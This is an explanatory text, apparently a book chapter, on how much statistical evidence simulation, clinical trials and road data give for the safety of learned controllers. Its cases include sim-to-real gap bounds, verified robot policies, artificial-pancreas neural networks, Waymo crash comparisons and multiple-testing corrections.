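By the same reasoning, the real success rate is at least the simulated success rate minus the distance.

Suppose the distance is 0.01. A simulated success rate of 0.90 then supports a claim of at least 0.89 for the real machine, a difference few developers would mind. But a simulated failure probability of one in a million supports an upper limit for the real machine of 0.010001, or about one in a hundred. Even reducing the simulated probability to one in a billion would lower that limit by only about 0.01% of its value.

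A real machine can reach that limit. An aircraft might behave exactly like the simulated one except on one landing in a hundred, when low sun reflects off a wet runway and the network steers onto the grass. If the simulator has no such reflections, the distance and the real failure probability are both about 0.01.

Small errors also accumulate. If the probabilities for the next moment can be wrong by 0.00005 at every step, the distance for a run of 200 steps can reach about 0.01.

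A limit on the ratio of real to simulated probabilities would support much stronger safety claims. If no kind of run were more than twice as likely in reality as in the simulator, the real failure probability would be at most twice the simulated one, so a simulated probability of one in a million would mean at most two in a million in reality. No such limit holds in the wet runway example, because wet runways occur in reality but never in the simulator. A developer who wants to rely on a ratio limit has to argue that the simulator leaves out nothing dangerous.

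### The cost of measuring the gap

To use the inequality, a tester has to know the distance. To show that it is below some value *g*, she must at least rule out a machine that matches the simulator except that, with probability *g*, it has an accident of a kind the simulator never produces. That takes about 3/*g* real runs, the same number as a zero-failure test of the real machine, which needs no simulator.

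| Gap | Real success rate supported by 0.90 in simulation | Real failure limit supported by one in a million in simulation | Real runs needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.85 | about 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | about 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 0.0001 | 0.8999 | about 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 0.000001 | 0.899999 | 2 in a million | about 3 million |

The figures in the last column are minimums, because measuring a difference in how often a common event occurs takes longer than showing that a rare event is absent. Estimating a single success rate to within 0.01 takes 18,445 real trials by Hoeffding's inequality, and those trials would measure the real success rate without the simulator.

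The tester also has to decide what counts as the same run. No simulated picture matches a real one pixel for pixel, so comparing complete camera recordings would give a distance of 1 and make the inequality uninformative. If she compares only passes and failures, the distance is the difference between the two failure probabilities, which she can't calculate without knowing the real one. Comparing the aircraft's path along the runway is a workable compromise, provided the path determines the score.

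A simulator can therefore reduce the number of real trials needed in only a few ways. Testers can assume something about the gap between the simulator and the real machine, for example that it changes gradually from one state to the next, or they can estimate averages instead of rare events.

### A map of the gap

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, assume gradual change. They compare a simple mathematical model of a machine with a detailed simulator that includes random disturbances. For a state *x* and a command *u*, the model predicts the next state *f*(*x*, *u*), while the simulator gives a random next state with some average. A stochastic simulation-gap function *γ* limits the difference for each component of the state, such as position or heading:

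|average next state in the simulator − *f*(*x*, *u*)| ≤ *γ*(*x*, *u*)

Unlike a single distance, *γ* can be large where the model is poor and small elsewhere. The method builds it as follows:

1. Choose sample states so close together that every possible state lies within a distance *ε* of one of them.
2. From each sample state, try every command, simulate one short time step 1,000 times and average the results.
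3. Fit a simple function that lies above the observed gap at every sample, with a margin for errors in the averages.
4. Add *Lε* to cover the states between samples, where *L* limits how fast the quantities involved can change, and another margin for sampling error.

An engineer then designs a controller that tolerates any disturbance up to *γ*. In one simulated test, a small wheeled robot had to avoid obstacles from a fixed starting position. It collided in 44 of 1,000 runs when its controller was built on an earlier gap function that did not account for randomness. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs, which puts its collision rate from that position below about 0.3% in the simulator.

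The theorem covers only the average trajectory, which can pass safely between two obstacles while individual runs hit one or the other. It also assumes limited randomness and a known limit on the rate of change, which the researchers estimate from data.

The stated confidence of 95.95% is also doubtful. The margins come from Chebyshev's inequality, under which the average of *N* results with variance at most *M* is off by more than *δ* with probability at most *M*/(*δ*²*N*). With the variance limits given for the robot, this formula gives a confidence of only about 57%. The proof also bounds the chance of error at each sample state separately, then applies that bound to all the states together, although with many averages, some will be wrong by chance.

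Most importantly, this gap is between a model and a simulator. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator is close to reality, and leave measuring the gap with real data to future work. The same method would require putting a real robot in every sample state and repeating every command 1,000 times.

### A verified region and a real quadrotor

Another approach is to make the controller tolerate so much variation in the simulator that modest differences between the simulator and the real machine do no harm. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, did this for a cart that balances a pole and for a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. They began with a small region of starting states in which a conventional controller is provably safe, assuming a simplified model of the machine is correct.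 They trained a neural network on sample runs from that region and then tested it on new random runs.

A run fails if the machine exceeds a safety limit, such as a maximum tilt, or if its score falls too far below the worst score in training. Failed runs go back into the training set, and training resumes. If none of 459 new runs fails, the researchers can use the zero-failure formula to claim with 99% confidence that at most 1% of runs from the region would fail. The program then stretches the region in one direction and repeats the process until it can't enlarge the region.

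The final region had 6.14 times the volume of the provably safe one for the cart, and 224 times the volume for the quadrotor. The cart's volumes are in four dimensions and the quadrotor's are in twelve, which include its position, its tilt and all its speeds. So in both cases the region became only about 1.57 times as wide in an average direction.

The researchers also trained four networks with standard reinforcement-learning methods, and the four had similar average scores. In simulation they exceeded a safety limit in 2.6% to 48% of runs, even when starting from the small original region. The researchers didn't test any of these networks on hardware, so the study doesn't show whether a network that fails verification also does worse on the real machine.

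Two verified networks went on to tests on real hardware, one of them trained with random noise in its sensor readings and commands. In simulation, the worst scores of the two cart networks were almost the same, 448 without noise training and 445 with it. On the real cart, the noise-trained network settled within 1.7 seconds from every starting position, while the other took 14 to 19 seconds. The simulated test did not reveal that difference. On the real quadrotor, the noise-trained network also flew the smoothest path, with and without a powerful fan blowing at it, and the conventional controller failed when the fan was on.

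Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for moving a controller to hardware, and propose region size as a measure of readiness. They base this on a comparison of networks from the first and last stages of training. The first-stage cart network trained without noise couldn't stabilize the pole, and the one trained with noise was less stable than its final version. Neither first-stage quadrotor network finished its course, but that comparison was run in a second, more detailed simulator, not in the air. The final networks had also trained for longer, which may explain the improvement as much as the size of the region does.

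The 1% limit applies to the simulator. A few successful hardware runs make a large gap between the simulator and the real machines less likely, but they cannot support a 1% limit for the real machines.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

For average performance, a small number of real trials can correct a large number of simulated ones. Badithela and colleagues run each real trial again in the simulator, with the same object in the same place, and add many trials in simulation only. Their method, SureSim, adapts a statistical technique called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the estimate is

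average score in the extra simulations + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 extra simulations. In 60 paired trials, each run both in reality and in the simulator, it succeeds 75% of the time in reality and 82% in the simulator. Subtracting that 7-point difference from 80% gives an estimated real success rate of 73%. Averaged over many repetitions, this estimate equals the real success rate, however biased the simulator is.

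The precision of a simple paired estimate depends on how well the simulator predicts individual real results. If real and simulated scores have the same variance *σ*² and a correlation of *ρ*, the difference between the two scores in a pair has variance 2*σ*²(1 − *ρ*), which is smaller than *σ*² only if *ρ* exceeds 0.5. If *ρ* is below 0.5, the paired estimate is less precise than one from the real trials alone.

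The experiments used a robot arm and about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. Software turned a photograph of each object into a three-dimensional model. One controller had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the researchers measured how well it handled the other objects. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 paired objects and 700 extra simulated ones, the average width of the 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. Based on the hardware trials saved, the researchers estimated that real trials alone would have needed over 25% more effort to reach the same width.

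A second controller started from four positions, one much harder than the others. The correlation was 0.59, and the method saved just over 20% of the real trials. When the researchers left out the hard position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator had identified the hard position but couldn't predict the smaller differences among the rest. Running more simulations does not solve this. Even with 50,000 extra runs in the case with the higher correlation, the interval stopped shrinking at a width set by the differences within the 60 pairs.

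The guarantee also requires the real and extra simulated objects to come from the same distribution. For the experiments, the researchers took the extra objects from existing digital collections and kept those similar to the real ones.

When unsafe events are rare, the method still needs many real trials to measure the gap between the simulator and the real machine. If an accident happens in one real trial in 1,000 and never in the simulator, there is a 94% chance that 60 pairs will include no accident. The correction for unsafe events would then be zero, and the claim would depend on the simulator alone.

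### Simulators that learned from video

Setting up a physics simulator for a new task can take months. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, instead used Veo 2, a Google DeepMind video model. They trained it further on robot recordings to generate what a robot's four cameras would show next, given their current images and a planned series of arm positions. The controller responds to the generated images with new movements, and the model continues the video from there.

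One study used a video model to predict how well eight versions of a controller for a two-armed robot would perform on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each run lasted eight seconds, and people judged from the video whether it succeeded. The study checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials, including later tests with altered scenes. The video model ranked the eight versions accurately. Its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones but rose roughly in a straight line with them.

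These findings are compatible because neither a ranking nor a correlation depends on the absolute success rates. If a simulator halved every success rate, its ranking and correlation would both be perfect, but a controller that succeeds 90% of the time on the real machine would appear to succeed only 45% of the time. A developer could still use that simulator to choose which version to keep. To check whether a controller meets a 95% success criterion, she would need real trials to find the correction, and she couldn't assume that the same correction holds for the next controller.

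The researchers also altered the scenes with an image editor and recreated the changes on a real table. For the best version of the controller, the model correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would hurt performance least, a coloured cloth more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, though over only a few conditions. With unfamiliar objects, every version did so badly that they were hard to tell apart. The videos helped to explain why. In one, the robot was told to pick up a pink brush but reached for a familiar banana.

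Generated video also allows tests that would be dangerous with people present. Choromanski and colleagues added hazards to the scenes and kept those in which the danger depended on what the robot did. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop as instructed without first removing a pair of scissors. They repeated both scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

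Falsification searches for failures, so the share of unsafe videos would not estimate how often a robot hurts someone in a real kitchen. A safe video is also weak evidence that the robot is safe, because the video model simulates contact and small objects poorly. In one video, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper holds another. For now, unsafe videos are best used to decide which scenes to check with real props.

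### Insulin and simulated patients

People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin. An automated system reads a glucose sensor and adjusts an insulin pump every few minutes, so the controller and the patient's body form a closed loop. Too small a dose leaves glucose high, which is a performance failure unless the level becomes extreme, but too large a dose can push glucose dangerously low within hours.

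In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials of insulin controllers. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, it contained 100 simulated adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children, each with bodily characteristics drawn at random from distributions for people with type 1 diabetes. It also modelled errors in the sensor and the pump.

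The accepted simulator still had large gaps. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that the 2008 and 2013 versions ignored changes in insulin sensitivity during the day, so the same meal had the same effect at breakfast and at dinner. A 2017 version corrected this. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* points out that the simulator also left out exercise, which changes patients' glucose.

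A rival simulator does include exercise. Its developers gave real patients and their virtual twins the same meals, exercise and control algorithm. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* reports that the outcomes did not differ significantly. But with about 20 patients, only a large difference would have been significant, and the developers tested only one algorithm.

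Simulated patients are useful for testing events that are too rare or too dangerous to stage with real patients. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* gives sensor dropouts, large calibration errors and unannounced meals as examples. A simulation can show what the controller does when a patient forgets to announce a meal, but data on how often patients forget has to come from real life. Some developers still test on animals, and *Validation in diabetic rats of a fully automated insulin delivery system* argues that no set of simulations can include every disturbance in a real test.

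In a trial led by Boris Kovatchev's centre in Virginia, 15 adults used an artificial pancreas controlled by a conventional algorithm and by a neural network trained to imitate it, for 20 hours each, in random order. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) calls this the first clinical trial of a data-driven system of this kind. The network needed a sixth of the algorithm's computing power, which matters in a small pump.

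Pryor and colleagues then tested a much smaller network called AIDANET at home (*Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems*, 2025). Six adults used it for a week and their usual treatment for another week. The table gives the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL as the measure of performance, and the share below 70 mg/dL as the measure of safety.

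| Trial | Treatment | Time in target range | Time below range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 adults, 20 hours | Neural network | 86% | 2.0% |
| 15 adults, 20 hours | Conventional algorithm | 87% | 1.8% |
| 6 adults, 7 days | AIDANET | 66.4% | 1.6% |
| 6 adults, 7 days | Usual treatment | 63.3% | 0.9% |

AIDANET's users spent about 45 minutes more per day in the target range, but also about 10 minutes more per day below it, so the safety measure got worse even as performance improved. The trial had only six people, so either change could be due to chance, and Pryor and colleagues call for larger trials.

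Close imitation of a trusted algorithm is more reassuring about performance than about safety. In the Virginia trial, the network's recommended dose differed from the algorithm's by an average of 0.031 units an hour for the same inputs, but an average that small could still include a rare large error. For AIDANET, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that 99% of the small automatic doses were within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's. If the system doses every five minutes, the 1% outside that range comes to about three doses a day. More reassuringly, the doses did not differ when glucose was already below 70 mg/dL.

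Time below 70 mg/dL is itself only a stand-in for the events doctors fear most, such as a patient losing consciousness. Neither trial had a serious adverse event. The neural network in the Virginia trial was used in 15 sessions without one, which shows with 95% confidence only that the probability is below 18% per session. AIDANET was used for 42 days, too few to rule out a serious event every two weeks, even if the days were independent.

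Larger trials could support a much stronger claim. To show that serious events happen less than once in ten years of use, researchers would need about 30 patient-years without one, such as 120 people using the controller for three months each. A trial of that size is affordable for a medical device, and it would test the controller on people's actual meals, exercise and forgetfulness.

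## What have driverless cars on public roads shown?

Driverless taxis have tested learned controllers on a larger scale than any laboratory could. Waymo runs driverless cars in American cities, using software that relies heavily on machine learning. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles. On ordinary streets they have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but they have not driven far enough for us to compare death rates with much confidence. California nevertheless barred them from its freeways in November 2026.

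### 275 million miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. At the time, Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. If each mile counts as a trial, the zero-failure formula gives, at 95% confidence,

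*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09/100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

Real cars will have some fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how much driving it would take to show an improvement. If the human rate is *h* and the cars' true rate is *λ*, their formula is

*n* = *λ* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*h* − *λ*))²

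The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The table compares deaths with more common events.

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Better than human drivers, if the true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

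The formula approximates the number of deaths by a normal distribution. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes this approach, used in several well-known estimates, as inaccurate when crashes are few. The approximation causes little error in the 20% case, because the fleet would have about 99 deaths in 11 billion miles. For a car with an 80% lower fatality rate, however, the formula gives 177 million miles, less than the 275 million needed even if there are no deaths. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles, with up to two deaths allowed. Showing that such a car is safer could therefore take about a twentieth of the driving needed in the 20% case.

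Another objection is that people don't judge a car by its mileage alone. A reliability researcher argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, that developers take many precautions before a car drives on public roads, so the realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence they already have. Zhao and colleagues' conservative Bayesian method can answer that question, but someone must first put a number on the earlier confidence.

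Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release. Waymo's record is compatible with that conclusion, because it comes from a taxi service already open to the public. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles in its four main cities by the end of 2025. Over the next six months, it drove about 92 million more in the same cities, which would have taken Kalra and Paddock's imaginary fleet of a hundred cars more than four years.

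### From crash counts to a percentage

American regulators require companies to report crashes involving automated cars. On its safety data site, Waymo reports that its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, counting crashes regardless of fault. That rate is 82% lower than Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, which is 3.77.

To put an interval around such a ratio, suppose Waymo's cars have *x* crashes in *m* miles and human drivers have *y* crashes in *M* miles. If crashes happen independently and at constant rates, both counts follow Poisson distributions, the standard model for counts of random events. Now take the *x* + *y* crashes together. If *r* is the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate, the chance that any one of them belongs to Waymo is

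*q* = *rm* / (*rm* + *M*)

The problem is now the same as estimating a success rate *q* from *x* successes in *x* + *y* trials. The Clopper-Pearson method gives lower and upper limits for *q*, and the formula *r* = *qM* / ((1 − *q*)*m*) converts them into limits for the ratio.

Human drivers cover so many miles that almost all the uncertainty in comparing their crash rate with Waymo's comes from Waymo's crash count. Waymo illustrates this with an earlier result of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, for which the confidence interval hardly changes whether the human data cover 100 million miles or trillions.

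The crash counts in the next table follow from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The intervals treat the human rate as exactly known.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

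The reduction in injury crashes has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier Waymo paper that found an 80% reduction over the first 7.1 million miles. The fleet has since driven 38 times as far, though its software has changed over that time.

The interval for serious crashes is wider, but even its lower end is a large reduction. The estimate is based on only three serious crashes, though, and that count could be too low. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and lists the crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Three more serious crashes would lower the estimated reduction from 95% to 90%.

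### Why deaths are harder

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. At Kalra and Paddock's national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, the upper limit on their fatality rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. With one death, the limit would be 1.75.

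The national rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo. It covers all roads and all vehicles, including motorcycles, whose fatality rate is about 20 times the average. A fair comparison needs the rate for passenger cars on the streets where Waymo operates.

Deaths may not have fallen by 82%, as injury crashes have. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. The change in deaths depends on which kinds of crash kill people, and a few unusual fatal crashes could change it a great deal.

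Waymo argues that its design avoids leading causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding, drunk driving and distraction. It also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own car in place of the drivers. When the simulated car replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided every collision, and when it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82%. This is good reason to expect fewer deaths from familiar kinds of crashes. But because the study began with crashes caused by people, it can't reveal a new kind of fatal crash that only a driverless car would cause.

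### Building the human benchmark

No agency keeps records of human driving comparable to Waymo's records of its own cars, so Waymo's researchers have to build the human benchmark themselves. They start with police crash reports and mileage estimates for the counties where the cars operate, and keep only the data for passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo uses, excluding freeways. They then have three more decisions to make.

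The first question is whether to count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. When a Waymo car collides with someone else's car, Waymo's record gains one crashed vehicle, so the matching human rate is 3.3. Using 1.9 instead would make Waymo's cars look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

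People also fail to report many crashes to the police. A federal study estimated the share at 32% for injury crashes, so Waymo divides the reported human rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%, down from 82%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to its cars.

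Finally, some parts of a city are more dangerous than others. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a taxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, it should be compared with human drivers who do the same, and their average would be 4.8. A fleet with 1.2 crashes per million miles is 57% below the first average and 75% below the second. Waymo weights its benchmark by location in this way.

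The confidence intervals do not account for errors in these adjustments. Waymo acknowledges that it is hard to calculate an interval for the reporting correction and that underreporting may vary by city. Its mileage data are annual averages, so it can't adjust for the time of day, though crash rates are generally higher late at night.

### Objections to the comparison

The average driver is a low standard for comparison. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) points out that the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on current road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

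Kalra and Paddock report that drunk drivers were involved in 41% of fatal crashes, distracted drivers in 10% and tired drivers in 2.5%. Even if no crash involved more than one of these factors, removing all these crashes would leave 46.5% of fatal crashes. Police probably miss some distraction, and injury crashes may have a different mix of causes. Still, a careful driver would need an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the average to match Waymo, and these factors alone don't seem large enough to explain that difference.

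Newer cars have better safety equipment, but this explains little of the difference between Waymo and human drivers. Researchers at the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

A driverless taxi also carries fewer people, and sometimes none, which could lower its injury count. Waymo responds by citing crashes in which its cars' airbags fired, which they do whether or not anyone is inside. These crashes were 95% rarer than in the human benchmark. The injury count also includes pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars, and injury crashes with pedestrians were 93% rarer.

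### An independent check

Waymo employees wrote most of the papers behind these results, but Waymo publishes the data needed to repeat the calculations. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

Its researchers took federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. For example, they counted a crash that set off an airbag, but not one where a person complained of pain and left the scene. By this standard, only 22% of 736 crashes were reportable. Sixty-four of them involved Waymo cars driving without a supervisor.

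Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles that the researchers judged people would report, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, a reduction of 68%. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 60% to 76%, but the researchers may also have misjudged which crashes people would report. If they had wrongly excluded as many Waymo crashes as they kept, Waymo's rate would still be 37% below the human rate.

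IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. The results for individual cities agree less well. In San Francisco, IIHS found only 35% fewer reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, its largest reduction in any city. In Austin, IIHS found a rate 4% *higher* than human drivers' rate, based on few miles, while Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes. Both analyses could be right, since they cover different years and kinds of crash, but the result for a single city depends on those choices.

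Neither analysis supports a claim about driving everywhere. Waymo's cities have little snow, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the data come only from urban roads Waymo had already mapped. Waymo's published comparison also leaves out freeways because the cars had driven too few miles on them.

### California closes its freeways

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. In May 2026 it paused these trips because its cars had been driving into construction zones. Its recall notice in June described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo resumed freeway trips later that year.

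On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. A video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, changed Waymo's permit on November 11 to exclude freeways. The DMV called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, the Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It then suspended freeway trips in its other cities, while its cars kept running on surface streets.

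The 82% reduction could not resolve the DMV's concern because it excluded freeways and counted only crashes. A car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone adds nothing to that count. Even an average that covered all roads could obscure such a problem. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes through a construction closure, and on those miles a car has 100 times the average human injury crash rate. The added danger to workers there would only change the overall reduction from 82% to 81%, because those miles would add just 1% of the human rate to the car's total.

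The entries also revealed a fault long before deaths or serious injuries could have. More than a dozen cars had made the same kind of mistake. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the DMV acted because the entries had continued after Waymo tried to fix the problem.

Paying more attention to averages is reasonable. When IIHS published its study, Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association said that regulators should rely on data from millions of miles and not on "a single viral video", according to Smart Cities Dive. The Interstate 280 video alone would have been weak evidence, but the DMV also had evidence of the repeated entries into work zones.

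Before its driverless cars can return to freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that it has corrected the problem and that the cars reliably recognize construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The announced condition sets no permitted failure rate. If the DMV wanted 95% confidence that a car wrongly enters fewer than one closure in 1,000, the zero-failure formula would require about 3,000 closures without a mistake. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, and those tests can help it collect that evidence.

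### Approving a new version

Waymo evaluates each new version of its software before release against acceptance criteria that cover the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and how the service operates. It does not use its crash statistics to decide whether a version is safe enough. For collision avoidance, one standard is a simulated human driver who is sober and always looking at the danger, which is a stricter standard than the average driver. Waymo then has to show that no unreasonable risk remains, using a structured argument backed by test results, called a safety case. On its safety data site, Waymo only outlines these criteria and gives no numerical thresholds.

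Crash data collected afterwards provide a check on whether this process works. The data from city streets support it, but the freeway episode is evidence against it, because the process presumably approved the software before the incidents in May and again before the trips resumed.

Government rules also leave much of the decision to the manufacturer. EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers to set their own acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. It gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but manufacturers may justify a different measure. At 25 miles an hour, that limit is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, less than half the American average in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. A zero-failure test would take 30 million hours, or about 750 million miles, so a manufacturer could not show by test-driving before approval that its cars meet this limit.

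The United Nations rules agreed in 2026 rely on a safety case, audits of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring once the cars are in use. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's Statement of Safety Principles to aim for automated vehicles that are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard excludes the drunk and distracted drivers who raise the average crash rate, but, as Waymo points out, nobody has a crash rate for careful drivers alone.

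### Records that outsiders cannot check

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, the only company to publish its driverless mileage. American companies have to report crashes but not miles. The researchers found 10 reportable crashes involving cars from Zoox, a competitor. If those cars had driven 2 million miles, their rate would be 5 crashes per million miles, worse than the human average of 4.06, but if they had driven 10 million, it would be 1 per million, better than Waymo's.

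Researchers can compare the mix of crashes without mileage data, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does. Intersection crashes make up 39% of the injury crashes in Waymo's human benchmark but only 8% of those involving Waymo's cars. A lower share is weak evidence of safety, because the share would also be lower if a company's cars had as many intersection crashes as human drivers and far more of every other kind.

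Systems that need a supervising driver are even harder to assess. Tesla publishes its own collision figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which requires a driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. Outsiders cannot recalculate these figures without the crash records and mileage, broken down by place and type of road. Even with complete data, the crash rate would describe the software and the driver together. An attentive driver may prevent crashes that the software would have caused. But IIHS warns that supervision is monotonous and that many drivers trust these systems too much. When IIHS calculated Waymo's driverless crash rate, it excluded 25 reportable crashes that happened under human supervision.

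## Does a test result survive retraining, selection and changed conditions?

A confidence bound calculated from one set of fresh trials applies only to one fixed controller and one operating distribution. If developers retrain the controller, pick it from many candidates because it passed, or move it to a place with different weather, the bound may no longer hold. Waymo's cars, for example, have driven more than 271 million miles, but the company changed their software along the way, so no single version drove all of those miles.

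### Picking the candidate that passed

Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a controller and puts each through 299 trials, enough to support a failure probability below 1 in 100. If all 20 are slightly worse than that, each has about a 5% chance of getting through without a failure. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

A regulator who sees only that version and its clean record cannot detect the problem. Stopping a test early gives one bad controller several chances to pass. Testing many candidates also raises the risk that a bad one passes, because each bad controller gets a chance.

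The Šidák correction, named after a Czech statistician, makes each test stricter so that the chance of *any* wrong pass stays at 5%. With *m* independent tests, the permitted error in each is

*ρ* = 1 − 0.95^(1/*m*)

For 20 candidates this is 0.256%, and the zero-failure formula then requires ln 0.00256 / ln 0.99, or 594 trials per candidate.

| Unsafe candidates | Chance that at least one passes a 299-trial test | Failure-free trials per candidate after correction |
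|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 299 |
| 5 | 23% | 457 |
| 20 | 64% | 594 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 754 |

The required number of trials grows slowly because each extra failure-free trial reduces the chance of a wrong pass by the same factor. But a longer test also rejects more good controllers. A controller with a tenth of the claimed failure rate completes 299 trials without failure 74% of the time, but 594 trials only 55% of the time.

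If all the candidates face the same simulated scenarios, their results are not independent. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of candidates, still works in that case and requires 597 trials per candidate instead of 594.

Choosing a version first and testing it afterwards usually takes fewer trials. The developer can pick a favourite by any method, then run 299 fresh trials on that version alone. If it fails and she tests the runner-up, she has had two chances to pass. The count of chances has to include every version that took the final test, even those she abandoned.

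### Checking plans while the car is moving

Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, apply the correction to plans that a vehicle makes as it drives. The software in their simulated racing car learns during the lap how well the tyres grip, though it uses no trained neural network. It starts with a wide range for the friction coefficient, 0.45 to 1.05, and narrows it from the car's movements. Some manoeuvres reveal more about grip than ordinary driving does, but they take extra time and may be dangerous.

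Each time the software replans, it generates pairs of candidate plans, one with an informative manoeuvre and one without. Both plans end with the car slowly following the centre line. The software simulates every plan 1,000 times with randomly drawn friction and disturbances, then computes an exact upper bound on the plan's failure probability. It keeps a pair only if both bounds are below a set limit. From the pairs that also stay within a limit on lost performance, it picks the manoeuvre likely to reveal the most.

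With up to 64 plans to test at each step, the Šidák correction allows an error probability of 0.0801% per test. The researchers used the slightly stricter Bonferroni value, 0.0781%. A plan with no failures in 1,000 simulations therefore gets an upper bound of 0.71% on its failure probability, whereas a single uncorrected test would give 0.30%.

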